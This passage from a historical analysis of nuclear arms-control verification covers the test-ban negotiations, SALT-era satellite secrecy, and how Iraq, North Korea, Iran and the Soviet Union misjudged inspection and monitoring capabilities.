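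The nuclear powers observed an informal halt in testing from late 1958 to August 1961. In 1962 an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, disclosed that US scientists had recorded hundreds of signals during the halt, some of which might have looked like secret explosions. The United States had not asked the Soviet Union about any of them because it feared upsetting the talks. The halt ended when the Soviet Union openly resumed testing, with about fifty explosions in three months.

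### Three inspections or seven

By 1962 the argument had narrowed to on-site inspections, in which a team would visit the place where a suspicious tremor had started and search for radioactive traces. The eight non-aligned countries in the disarmament talks offered a joint memorandum as a compromise. An early draft stated fairly clearly that a country had to admit inspectors. Ambassador Arthur Lall of India insisted on vaguer wording, and the eight then refused to explain what they meant. Both sides accepted the text as a basis for negotiation, and each read its own position into it. The vagueness kept the talks going for two months but did not settle the dispute.

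The United States had first asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, then lowered its request to 12. In October 1962 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, told Fedorov privately that if Moscow accepted a small number, Washington could probably lower its own. He named no figure, and Dean later mentioned eight to ten to a Soviet diplomat. Khrushchev came to believe that Washington would accept three. By his own account he persuaded his Council of Ministers to offer that, and in December he wrote to Kennedy proposing two or three. Kennedy was delighted at first, but replied that the American figure was eight to ten. Khrushchev said afterwards that he felt betrayed. This claim served his interests, but some American officials conceded that the misunderstanding may have been honest.

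In February 1963 the United States reduced its demand to seven inspections a year, against the Soviet offer of three, and the two sides got no closer. The difference mattered less than one might expect from the dispute. According to FAS, about 170 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4 occurred in the Soviet Union each year, and about 75 of them would remain unidentified. Suppose Moscow hid one test among those 75, and inspectors chose sites at random and always found the evidence at the right one. Seven inspections would catch the test about 9 per cent of the time, and three about 4 per cent. If Moscow carried out five tests in a year, the chance of catching at least one would be about 38 per cent with seven inspections and 18 per cent with three. The state in the earlier examples complies if it expects a detection probability above 20 per cent. Neither number of inspections would deter it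 from a single test, but seven would deter it from the series of five.

Both simplifying assumptions are wrong, in opposite directions. The West would not have chosen at random which events to inspect, because it planned to pick them using its own intelligence. But investigators at Rainier had needed more than two months to find radioactive material, even though they knew exactly where to look.

American officials did not agree on the number of inspections either. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, would reportedly have accepted six, and Wiesner thought five would be safe. Senate approval mattered at least as much as the seismology. Senator Hubert Humphrey, who supported a ban, told foreign delegates that the Senate would reject a treaty with only three inspections.

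In that debate, opponents could use honest statements about detection against a treaty. Adrian Fisher of the government's disarmament agency acknowledged in a published letter that individual Soviet tests could go unnoticed, though a whole series would probably be detected. Senator Thomas Dodd, in a reply that FAS reprinted, objected to the word "probably" and argued that a treaty resting on a probability was no protection. Fisher was describing deterrence, which can work when detection is far from certain, but Dodd wanted a guarantee that seismometers could not provide.

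The treaty that the three powers signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. It provided for no inspectors or control posts. Its supporters admitted that some banned tests might go undetected. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, had told senators in 1962 that the American ability to detect explosions in outer space was "very limited", and it was clear that very small tests in the air over Soviet territory could escape notice. Kennedy's administration counted on being ready to resume its own tests quickly if Moscow cheated. Public knowledge of these gaps did not prevent the treaty, because the tests that could go undetected mattered less to either side than the tests the treaty stopped.

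### A network that publishes its limits

The United States greatly increased its spending on seismology after 1960, and the science improved. *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, written by seismologists, expressed certainty that a feasible network could soon detect a secret underground programme with explosions as small as 1 kiloton. The Senate took until 1990 to approve two treaties from the 1970s that limited underground explosions, after nearly a decade of debate and new protocols on verification, according to van der Vink and Paine.

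The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans every nuclear explosion. It is not yet in force, but its organisation in Vienna already operates a monitoring network of about 300 stations. They record seismic waves, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Member states receive the data. The organisation publishes the network's capabilities and puts its detection limit at about 500 tonnes of TNT, or half a kiloton. None of the parties in Geneva in 1958 was willing to be this open about its own system.

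In the speech of 6 February 2026 that the Deep Cuts Commission describes, Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, alleged that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes and had muffled its explosions to hide them. Robert Floyd, the head of the test ban organisation, answered that its monitoring network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time.

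Later in February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, cited a magnitude 2.75 signal recorded at a station in Kazakhstan and said there was very little chance that it was anything but an explosion. Floyd confirmed that the station, which belongs to the network, had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. He said they were far below the 500-tonne level and that the cause could not be determined from these data alone.

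The organisation had published its limit, so anyone could see that its first answer proved little. Suppose an observer thought a secret test 30 per cent likely beforehand, and the network would recognise a muffled test of a few hundred tonnes only 5 per cent of the time. Learning that the network had recognised nothing should lower the observer's estimate only to 29 per cent. If the alleged test had been an unmuffled one of several kilotons, which the network would recognise perhaps 95 per cent of the time, the same answer should lower the estimate to about 2 per cent. The answer therefore gave little support to China's denial.

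Because of the limit, the United States also had to make its own case, which was weaker than DiNanno's confidence implied. Yeaw strengthened it by pointing to a recording that other governments could examine, something neither side had been willing to do with its own system in 1958. But his conclusion went further than Floyd thought the recording could support. Washington may have had other intelligence that it kept secret, but without seeing it, outsiders had no good reason to treat the charge as proven. The false alarm over Novaya Zemlya was another reason for caution.

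Floyd came out of the exchange with the most credibility. If his organisation had promised to catch every test, the two faint signals from Kazakhstan would have embarrassed it, and its first answer would have looked like a cover-up. But publishing a detection limit helps a cheater judge how small a test has to be to escape detection, and it lets an accuser make a charge that the network cannot refute. An on-site inspection might have revealed more, but the treaty permits inspections only once it is in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

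## Satellites, secrecy and the SALT treaties

When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles in 1972, they relied on satellites that neither government would publicly admit to having to check compliance. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests, by contrast, publishes what its network can miss.

### A phrase both sides could sign

President Kennedy imposed the secrecy early in his term. Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and according to Richelson, Kennedy feared they would try to interfere with satellites next, especially if Washington openly said it was photographing the Soviet Union from space. Some of his advisers thought a hidden programme would be easier to portray as illicit. In 1962 the Pentagon classified the details of all its military space programmes so the reconnaissance launches would not stand out from the rest.

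A few officials wanted to mislead as well as conceal. *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson, 2007) describes a meeting in October 1960 at which someone suggested deceiving both the American public and the Soviet Union by reporting successful satellites as failures. In 1967 a memo, probably by a CIA official, raised the possibility of admitting that American satellites could show details 3 to 10 feet across, while implying that the country needed nothing better. By then the best satellites could show details of about 2 feet, according to a flyer from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the agency that ran them. Either plan would have deliberately understated monitoring capability, and the documents record that intent. Nothing in Richelson's collection shows that the government adopted either plan.

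Soviet objections to "space espionage" faded once the Soviet Union had its own reconnaissance satellites, and by 1969 both sides needed a way to refer to satellites in a treaty. Notes in the NRO's *Impact of SALT Ratification on NRP* describe how the American position developed. In May 1969 a committee of senior officials concluded that satellites were the only feasible means of monitoring a limit on strategic arms. American delegates were allowed to tell the Soviet side that "national means of verification" included "information-gathering satellites", but not how well the satellites worked. In July the director of central intelligence told the delegates to "keep the Soviets uncertain about the precise state of U.S. knowledge". They were to let the Soviets describe their own weapons first, and to mention American intelligence only where the Soviets already knew the United States had it, as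 with photographs of weapons on parade.

These written instructions are an example of strategic ambiguity. They required delegates to hide both the strengths and the weaknesses of the satellites, without requiring anyone to make a false claim.

In May 1969 the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, proposed an openly acknowledged satellite used only to check compliance with the treaty, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history based on declassified files. The secret satellites could then stay secret, and if one of them found a violation, the open satellite would give Washington a reasonable basis for challenging Moscow in public. The government did not adopt the proposal. NRO staff later wrote that the idea had once had merit but that an early treaty would leave no time to build the satellite.

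The satellites also made one possible ban harder to write. Both countries were developing missiles that could release several warheads towards separate targets, and negotiators considered banning tests of them. American satellites also released multiple objects, the capsules that returned their film to Earth. Two of the types then flying carried two capsules each, and the next, HEXAGON, would carry four. In October 1969 Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO reported that his office had been unable to define warhead tests in a way that excluded film returns. The Soviet Union might therefore have accused the United States of violating the ban with its own monitoring satellites. The negotiators put off the question of multiple warheads.

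Article XII of the 1972 treaty on missile defences committed each side to verify compliance using the "national technical means of verification at its disposal", not to interfere with the other side's means, and not to deliberately conceal things in ways that impeded them. The ban on concealment did not require any change in existing construction practices. It was meant to reduce the main danger of openness, which was that a rival would hide things once it knew how it was being watched. However, a government could enforce the ban only if it noticed the concealment.

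### Optimism inside Washington

According to The Space Review, American officials had surprisingly little early doubt that satellites could verify a treaty. They had some basis for this confidence. In 1968 intelligence analysts stated flatly that the Soviet Union had started no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year, because they were sure satellites would have photographed any.

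The NRO's staff were more cautious. In the NRO's *Verification Papers* (1970), an Air Force major complained that several papers the CIA had drafted for the National Security Council praised the satellites without mentioning limits such as bad weather. He feared that the council would place "blind" faith in the satellites, and he wanted someone to explain the limits to Henry Kissinger, "so that false faith will not prevail".

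Weather alone could greatly reduce a satellite's chance of detecting a missile site. Suppose a satellite has a 90 per cent chance of spotting a new site in clear weather, but cloud covers the area on half of its passes. The chance of detection on any one pass is then 45 per cent. Analysts know that a photograph of cloud proves nothing, so forgetting the weather does more harm when officials promise beforehand what the evidence will show than when analysts read it.

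In the NRO's *Debriefing on the SALT Negotiations* (1971), Major Frederick Hofmann wrote in January 1971 that a colleague, Major Harold Coyle, was trying to "temper the optimism which all parties seem to evidence" about the NRO's systems. Hofmann added that Coyle had helped get all the agencies to agree on a realistic assessment. A month later, however, Coyle wrote in another NRO memo that he was still trying to moderate the "patent optimism regarding verification" in draft studies. He also complained that other agencies had been speaking for his office about what its satellites could verify.

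The optimism therefore risked misleading the National Security Council and the officials preparing the American negotiating position. None of these documents shows that the Soviet Union believed the same inflated picture, or even heard it. The optimism appeared in secret papers that American officials wrote for one another, which is good evidence that it was sincere, since a bluff would have had to reach the Soviets. Some of these officials may have leaned towards optimism because they wanted a treaty, but no document shows that anyone knowingly exaggerated.

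The need to protect budgets could also have encouraged optimism about satellite monitoring. When the Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON in 1969 to save money, the CIA helped to rescue it by arguing that the American proposals for SALT depended on the satellite's photographs. The NRO stood to gain from such arguments, so warnings about overconfidence from its staff are more believable than the same warnings from opponents of the treaty would have been.

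The United States also publicly told Moscow which tests it would look for before it was sure it could detect them. American officials worried that Moscow might disguise a missile defence system as ordinary air defence, so the United States declared which tests it would treat as evidence of this, such as firing an air defence missile at an incoming warhead or to a height that no aircraft could reach. Allen, by then a major general, wrote to the director of the NRO in August 1972 that the declaration "implies a firm obligation to provide the necessary intelligence". He thought this would be hard because a Soviet programme of this kind would by definition be secret, photographs would probably not settle the matter, and the Soviet side could test without sending the radio signals that American antennas recorded.

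### Ten days in June 1972

The debate about admitting to the satellites intensified in the weeks after the two governments signed the agreements. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*, Kenneth Rush, the deputy secretary of defense, proposed on 7 June that officials tell Congress that satellites were a means of verification, without giving details. Gerard Smith, who had led the negotiations, saw no problem, saying the secret had been "a king without clothes for the last ten years". Kissinger seemed ready to agree, and asked whether everyone accepted this approach. General Royal Allison then objected on behalf of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had already had a similar reference removed from the text for Congress. The CIA's representative also preferred to leave out any mention of satellites. The meeting ended with a request for each agency's views by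 the next day.

The NRO's *White House Decision Not to Disclose "Fact Of"* (1972) recounts what followed. On 8 June Melvin Laird decided to support a limited admission, which the CIA, the State Department and the arms control agency also supported. The president's science adviser, Edward David, strongly opposed it. Kissinger left for Japan without a clear decision. On 17 June his deputy, Alexander Haig, told the agencies that the government would not reveal what types of system it used.

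The NRO's staff welcomed this "rather sudden and curious turn of events" but did not know the reason. They guessed that Kissinger thought disclosure would bring no real benefit for ratification and was unsure how the Soviet Union and third countries would react. Richelson records that two of Kissinger's aides had also advised against disclosure. The staff did not mention deterrence, and if they guessed right, Kissinger was not trying to make Moscow overestimate American satellites.

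By then the president had already mentioned a satellite in public. In his letter sending the agreements to Congress, he wrote that the treaty would prohibit interference with "a satellite in orbit used for verification". Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, quoted these words in the NRO's *Security Guidance Concerning National Technical Means of Verification of SALT Agreements* (1972). Helms reminded the intelligence agencies that the secrecy rules still applied in full. When the Joint Chiefs asked how this could be consistent with the letter, Kissinger's staff told them to read the reference as hypothetical.

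Secrecy made it hard for officials to defend the agreements in public. In 1974 William Colby, the director of central intelligence, told Kissinger that officials who were asked publicly about verification had to break the secrecy rules or seem evasive. Secrecy also made it harder to complain to Moscow. A Soviet missile defence radar near Moscow once tracked an American satellite that collected radio signals, and the United States could have treated this as interference. The Space Review reports that the State Department wanted to protest, but the NRO did not want Moscow to learn that the satellite had recorded the radar.

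### A camera that Moscow missed

The strongest evidence that secrecy about a monitoring system can be useful comes from the KH-11, which the NRO first launched on 19 December 1976. The KH-11 sent its pictures down by radio almost at once, whereas earlier photographic satellites dropped film that took days to reach analysts.

*Soviets Learned of Spy Satellite From U.S. Manual* (Wilson, 1978), a Washington Post story, quoted unnamed American officials who said that the Soviet Union had "misclassified" the KH-11 as a satellite without cameras. Both countries normally hid sensitive work when the other's photographic satellites passed overhead, but the Soviets did not do so for the KH-11 for more than a year. Then William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, sold them the satellite's technical manual for $3,000.

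A first-hand account by Craig Covault, then a reporter at the magazine *Aviation Week*, supports the story. By early 1977 he had worked out most of what the satellite did, and he went to see General David Jones of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Covault (2016), in *The Inside Story of How Aviation Week's Decision to Sit on One*, admits that he bluffed by presenting his guesses as firm knowledge, and recalls that Jones replied that he was exactly right. Jones also told him that intercepted messages showed the Soviets had discussed the new satellite a great deal and concluded that it was probably an advanced weather satellite. They were therefore leaving missile silo doors open as it passed, and the United States was seeing details of the warheads for the first time. Covault agreed to hold his article.

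Covault's account has weaknesses. He published it almost forty years later, and he dates the sale of the manual to the summer of 1978. The indictment that Judge Cummings summarised in Kampiles's appeal says the sale took place in Athens on 23 February 1978. Jones also had a motive to make the secret sound valuable, since he was trying to stop a magazine from printing it. But he made his claim about a year before the sale, so nobody can have invented it afterwards to explain the damage Kampiles did. An article in the CIA's files treated it as an open question whether the Soviets had failed to recognise the KH-11. Covault's and Jones's accounts both trace back to American officials. The story is probably true, but it can't be proved without Soviet records.

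If it is true, concealment gave the United States about fourteen months of unusually good pictures, from the launch to the sale. Neither Covault nor Wilson reports that the pictures exposed a treaty violation. The satellite cannot have deterred one during those months, because Moscow did not know it was a camera. There is no sign that Washington told anyone the satellite was for weather, so the Soviet mistake came from American silence rather than a lie.

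After the sale, the Soviets began moving some weapons out of view when the KH-11 passed. Many American specialists blamed the manual, although officials told Wilson they could not be sure it was the only reason. Intelligence professionals called the loss a disaster. Administration officials thought it less serious for arms control, because only some targets could move. The Soviets could hide an SS-20, a medium-range missile on a mobile launcher, or a Backfire bomber, but not a missile silo or a submarine under construction. SALT I limited silos and submarines but did not cover the SS-20 or the Backfire. Green and Long's argument that a state can safely reveal a capability when its rival would be slow to respond therefore applies well to the silos and submarines, but poorly to the SS-20 and the Backfire.

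### Carter's announcement

By the summer of 1978 the Carter administration was negotiating SALT II, and critics were saying that the Soviet Union had cheated on SALT I. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) argued that verification had to guard against small violations that together might change the military balance. Government spokesmen who answered such critics could mention only "national technical means".

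A paper prepared for the decision argued that speaking plainly about satellites would remove any impression that the administration was covering up a weak case. It also pointed out that little secrecy was left to protect. President Johnson had told an audience in Tennessee in the 1960s that satellites photographed Soviet missiles, and Carter himself had mentioned satellite photography on a radio programme in 1977. Blake (1978), replying from the CIA in *Satellite Reconnaissance Security Policy Alternatives*, thought that an admission without photographs would be "an empty shell which will not convert any Doubting Thomases". But the paper acknowledged that published photographs would reveal something about the cameras' design and might lead other countries to hide more.

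Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Paul Warnke, the head of the arms control agency, pressed for an admission that the United States used photographic satellites. Carter approved it on 21 September and made it in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center on 1 October. The admission did not cover the satellites' capabilities or their pictures.

Two weeks later the State Department surveyed the reactions, and the CIA circulated the findings in *Reactions to the President's Acknowledgment of the Fact of Satellite Photoreconnaissance* (1978). Congressional offices mostly saw the announcement as "a bit of a non-event". No ally, foreign newspaper or UN delegation had reacted badly. A Soviet diplomat, Vasev, called photographic satellites the "backbone" of verification for both sides, and warned only that third countries might be sensitive about them. France wanted an international agency to verify arms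 agreements by satellite, and because of the announcement Washington, which opposed the idea, would now have to argue against it in public.

The announcement did not bring the hoped-for benefit either. Officials who gave talks about SALT found that it had not fully reassured audiences, who wanted to hear about the hardware. The State Department concluded that the government might eventually have to say more.

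This evidence shows that disclosure did little harm in 1978, at least in the first few weeks, but not that Kissinger was wrong to refuse it in 1972. By 1978 the Soviet Union had relied on its own satellites for six more years under a treaty that protected them, and it had already bought the manual for the best American satellite.

### Encrypted signals

The Soviet encryption of missile test signals is the usual example of what happens when a rival learns how it is watched. These signals, called telemetry, report a missile's performance to its engineers, and anyone who can record and read them can estimate what the missile can carry. SIPRI dates the encryption to the mid-1970s and attributes it to espionage.

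The best-known of these spies were Christopher Boyce, who worked for an American satellite contractor, and his friend Andrew Daulton Lee. They sold documents to Soviet officials in Mexico City from 1975 until their arrest in January 1977. The date "mid-1970s" for the first encrypted Soviet tests is too vague to show whether the sale could have caused the encryption. It may have done so if the encryption began in 1976, but not if it began in 1974.

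Other evidence suggests that Moscow had reasons, apart from anything a spy told it, to suspect that its telemetry was being intercepted. The Space Review records that American planners were already discussing a ban on suppressing telemetry in October 1969, before the first advanced satellite for collecting it was launched in June 1970. In 1972 Allen noted that the Soviets were increasingly using techniques to avoid satellite detection. Much of the interception also took place at ground stations around the Soviet border and from ships and aircraft, which were harder to hide than a satellite's purpose.

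Carter's announcement cannot have caused the encryption, which had already started. The announcement also concerned cameras, and Richelson notes that the United States did not admit to collecting signals from space until 1996. Espionage may well have sped up or widened the encryption, but the dates do not show that it caused it.

As a compromise, SALT II let each side encrypt its telemetry except where doing so impeded verification of the treaty. To enforce this rule strictly, the United States would have had to tell Moscow which signals it needed, and doing so would have revealed which ones it could record and understand. Keeping that secret weakened the rule, and in the 1980s the two governments argued over whether Soviet encryption broke it.

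### The fight over SALT II

In early 1979 the United States lost two listening posts in northern Iran because of the revolution there. The posts had recorded telemetry from the main Soviet missile test range in Kazakhstan. Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II that June, so the Senate took up the treaty soon after the United States had lost part of its system for checking it.

Officials gave very different estimates of how long recovery would take. Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, reportedly told senators in a closed hearing that the United States would not fully replace what it had lost until 1984. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, said publicly that it would take about a year to regain enough to verify SALT II. Both could have been right, because Turner was describing the whole intelligence capability and Brown only the part that the treaty needed. Nothing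 shows that either man was bluffing, though to a newspaper reader one of them seemed to be misleading the country. Neither could publish the list of signals that would have explained the difference.

A partial loss would also have mattered less for some rules than for others. Suppose a new missile needs 20 test flights, and the remaining stations have only a 10 per cent chance of making a usable recording of each. They would still have an 88 per cent chance of recording at least one, which would probably be enough to reveal a wholly new missile. Such sparse recordings would help much less in checking the rule against changing a missile's throw-weight by more than 5 per cent, which requires precise measurement. As early as 1969, an NRO officer had observed that a proposal to control throw-weight came with no indication of how to verify it.

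Brown's scale made such distinctions harder to explain, because a chance of detection high enough to deter could still count as "low" confidence. A senator who heard "low" could reasonably think the Soviets would get away with cheating. In the public debate, people took this description of American knowledge as a prediction about Soviet behaviour.

The administration could make its case to senators in classified briefings on monitoring, but secrecy made an honest claim nearly impossible to prove to the public, to whom senators had to answer. Some officials wanted to publish satellite photographs, which would have solved only part of the problem. Photographs could show that the United States was able to count silos, but few critics doubted that. Monitoring the harder provisions depended on intercepted signals, and the satellites that collected them were still secret.

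Even full disclosure might not have won the argument. Some of the uncertainty was real, and opponents could quote an honest estimate of 50 per cent as easily as supporters could, much as Senator Dodd had seized on the word "probably" in 1963. In January 1980, after Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone the treaty. The Senate never voted on SALT II, so nobody learned whether better proof would have won its approval.

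## Violators who misjudged the inspectors

In the dispute over SALT II, American senators had to guess what Soviet officials thought of American sensors. But for a handful of violations, later evidence gives some idea of what the violator was thinking. Iraqi officials talked after losing a war, an Iranian negotiator gave a frank speech, and a Soviet official kept his papers. In each case, it is possible to ask how good the monitoring was and how good the violator thought it was.

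### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, so IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. Iraq did much of its secret weapons work at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, which the inspectors visited, but in buildings it had not declared. According to the IAEA, its inspectors had no authority to enter those buildings. The press had speculated for years about secret work, but the IAEA notes that national sources held what little additional information was available. In an interview published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, an inspector recalls that when the agency prepared a team for Iraq in 1991, satellite photographs showed a huge area behind the earth banks at Tuwaitha.

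Iraqi officials seem to have understood the inspection system well. Iraq had about 26 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in reactor fuel, close to the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for a first bomb. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* describes a crash programme, begun after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, to turn this fuel into a weapon. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq planned to divert the fuel after the routine inspection that November. Inspectors came about twice a year, so Iraq could expect months to pass before anyone counted the fuel again.

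The inspection reassured other governments. According to Hansard (1990), the official record of the British Parliament, the IAEA announced on 27 November that its inspectors could account for all the material under safeguards, the agency's system of checks. Two weeks later a member of Parliament asked the government to seek a report on how reliable the inspection was. Douglas Hogg, a Foreign Office minister, declined because, he said, "we have confidence in the IAEA's safeguards inspection procedures." In November 1991, Hogg acknowledged that Iraq had circumvented those safeguards (Hansard, 1991).

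The IAEA's announcement may well have been accurate, but it covered only the material Iraq had declared and was no evidence about the buildings the inspectors never entered. Similarly, when the test ban network detects nothing, that is only weak evidence that no small muffled explosion took place. In his answer, Hogg extended confidence in the count to the system as a whole. Nothing suggests that he or the agency was bluffing, but a potential violator's neighbours were as reassured as they would have been by a bluff.

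Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* reports that Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA, insisted that only a lack of information had kept his inspectors from uncovering the truth. He had an interest in this explanation, but it fits the facts. Iraq expected its separate, secret enrichment programme to produce large amounts of bomb material by the mid-1990s, and inspectors gained the right to search for it only because Iraq lost the war over Kuwait. IAEA (1991) records that the agency's board concluded from their findings that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement.

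### North Korea in 1992

North Korea let inspectors in just as the inspectors' laboratory methods were improving. In May 1992 it declared it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, all of it in 1990. Blix visited soon afterwards and saw an enormous unfinished plant, which the North Koreans called a chemical laboratory. Inspectors took samples there, partly by wiping surfaces to pick up particles too small to see.

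These samples could reveal when the plutonium had been separated. Plutonium-241, one form of reactor-made plutonium, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. The ratio of americium to remaining plutonium-241 is about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in 1990, samples from 1992 should all have given roughly the same ratio. The IAEA instead concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium on at least three occasions, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

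The IAEA also found that the plutonium North Korea presented did not match its waste. Any plutonium separated alongside that waste had to be somewhere, so the agency suspected that North Korea had kept some back. According to the IAEA, officials raised the discrepancies with the North Korean atomic energy minister at a meeting in Vienna at the end of November.

PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* gives the best available account of what North Korea expected. Demetrius Perricos, a senior inspector, recalls that the IAEA had gained access to this kind of sample analysis through its work in Iraq, so quickly that nobody had yet reported what it could do. North Korea voluntarily allowed the inspectors to take samples, two years before the agency could have required it. "They didn't know how powerful it was," says a colleague. The inspectors were proud of the technique and inferred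 this from North Korea's behaviour. Officials in Pyongyang may also have thought that refusing would make them look guilty. But their behaviour changed after the results came in, which fits the inspectors' account.

The United States then gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures missing from North Korea's declaration. According to the United Nations, both were of a type normally used to store nuclear waste, and North Korea had disguised them with planted trees and other camouflage. Perricos says that analysts recognised the design because a waste site in Iraq had the same supplier. North Korea called the buildings military and refused entry. It had already withdrawn an offer of access at any time and place when the IAEA's board formally supported a special inspection in February 1993, and it refused that inspection too.

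American intelligence had watched the North Korean programme for years. According to the CIA, its analysts saw no basis for concern in 1983, but by April 1984 they had identified a reactor that could make significant quantities of weapons-grade plutonium. Satellites could find the reactor but not measure how much plutonium North Korea had separated. The laboratory could show that the declared history was false, but North Korea did not know the laboratory could do this when it separated the plutonium, so that ability could not have deterred it.

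### Iran in 2003

Iran kept its enrichment plant at Natanz secret until reports exposed it in the summer of 2002. Inspectors later took wipe samples at Iranian sites. The U.S. National Academies study *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* notes that the inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran had not declared, in a facility for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

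Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, gave Iran's account to a council of senior officials in a speech that an Iranian journal later printed. Rouhani (2005), in *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier*, recalls that "we were happy" when the inspectors came to take samples, because officials expected the results to clear them. The politicians did not know that Iran's imported machines were already contaminated, and the technical staff did not fully know either. This mistake differs from North Korea's because Iranian officials misjudged their own equipment and perhaps not the laboratory.

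Wipe sampling found contamination that undermined Iran's account of its programme and helped to expose enrichment tests it had never reported. In October 2003, Iran admitted to enriching small amounts of uranium in these tests. The particles did not prove that Iran had made highly enriched uranium, and they probably came from abroad.

Rouhani also describes how officials learned what else the IAEA knew. China and Russia had reported their dealings with Iran to the agency. The IAEA also had a student's dissertation that described one secret test and a journal article by a scientist who had worked on another project. While Iran was preparing a full declaration, an IAEA official advised it to be sure to include a particular test from ten or twelve years earlier. Rouhani took this to mean that the agency knew all about it. Because Iranian officials could not tell what else it knew, they had a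 reason to declare more than they otherwise might have. Of these cases, this is perhaps the clearest example of useful ambiguity about monitoring, and it came after the violation, when Iran was deciding how much to admit.

Rouhani's speech should be read with some caution, because he was defending his decision to cooperate with the inspectors and insisted that Iran had never wanted a bomb. It also shows that Iranian officials disagreed about the threat. The atomic energy organisation thought the IAEA's questions were a minor problem, while the foreign ministry warned of serious trouble. Officials had also assumed that the programme would become public eventually, but they wanted to keep it secret "for a while", so they cared about how soon the inspectors would find out.

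### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Soviet Union built its illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk expecting American satellites to see it. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar in the interior could also help direct a nationwide defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. One of its buildings was about 270 feet tall.

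*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study for an American think tank, reports that American officials had thought such a violation very unlikely because they believed their satellites were almost certain to detect it. Soviet officials also expected the satellites to find the radar quickly, but they cheated anyway. They had overrated the monitoring. American intelligence took a year or more to find the radar, for the reason Dewey gave.

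Former Soviet officials say that the Soviets chose the illegal site mainly because of cost. The legal site, near Norilsk in the far north, had permafrost and lacked road and rail links. Two Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, wrote that the defence minister and the general staff settled the argument. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) quotes their remark that nobody could have imagined "such serious political complications". Some American defence officials doubted this account and thought that the chosen site suited a missile defence. But Hoffman's *The Glasnost tours* (2010) points out that a secret 1986 CIA assessment also concluded that the radar closed a gap in the warning system and that the Soviets had chosen the site because of transport and cost.

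Moscow maintained in public that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but its officials knew otherwise. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms issues for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in a note that the radar contradicted the treaty. In November 1987 Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, signed a memorandum that suggested ways to trade the radar for American concessions. The National Security Archive has published both documents. In 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" and that the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Hoffman finds the claim about the four years dubious, given the memorandum.

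Soviet planners apparently expected to keep the radar and put up with some complaints. If so, Iklé's warning applied, and no claim about satellites, true or false, could have deterred them. They misjudged the response, because Washington demanded for six years that Moscow dismantle the radar, and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1989. Koch and colleagues credit both American persistence and Gorbachev's wish for better relations, and note that Washington threatened few specific penalties. A firmer threat might have worked in 1979, when the Soviet government reportedly approved the radar, but there is no way to confirm this from the record.

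The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* is more favourable, arguing that the treaty succeeded because it made such cheating visible long before it mattered militarily. Soviet radars of this type took about five to seven years to build, and analysts thought work on this one had begun in 1981 or 1982. The United States found it in July 1983, several years before it was likely to be finished. The satellites did not deter the violation, but they gave Washington time to stop it.

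### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but provides for no inspectors. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme after signing and hid much of it in institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials were suspicious, but the scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992, and the United States, Britain and Russia set up a joint process to bring Russia into compliance.

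Monitoring was weak here partly because there was little a satellite could recognise. As Roberts notes, the convention permits defensive work and bans offensive work, and the line between them is unclear. Governments had never claimed that the monitoring was very effective, so they had not overrated it. Koch and colleagues think that some agreements of this kind will inevitably be violated but can still be worth having because they set international norms.

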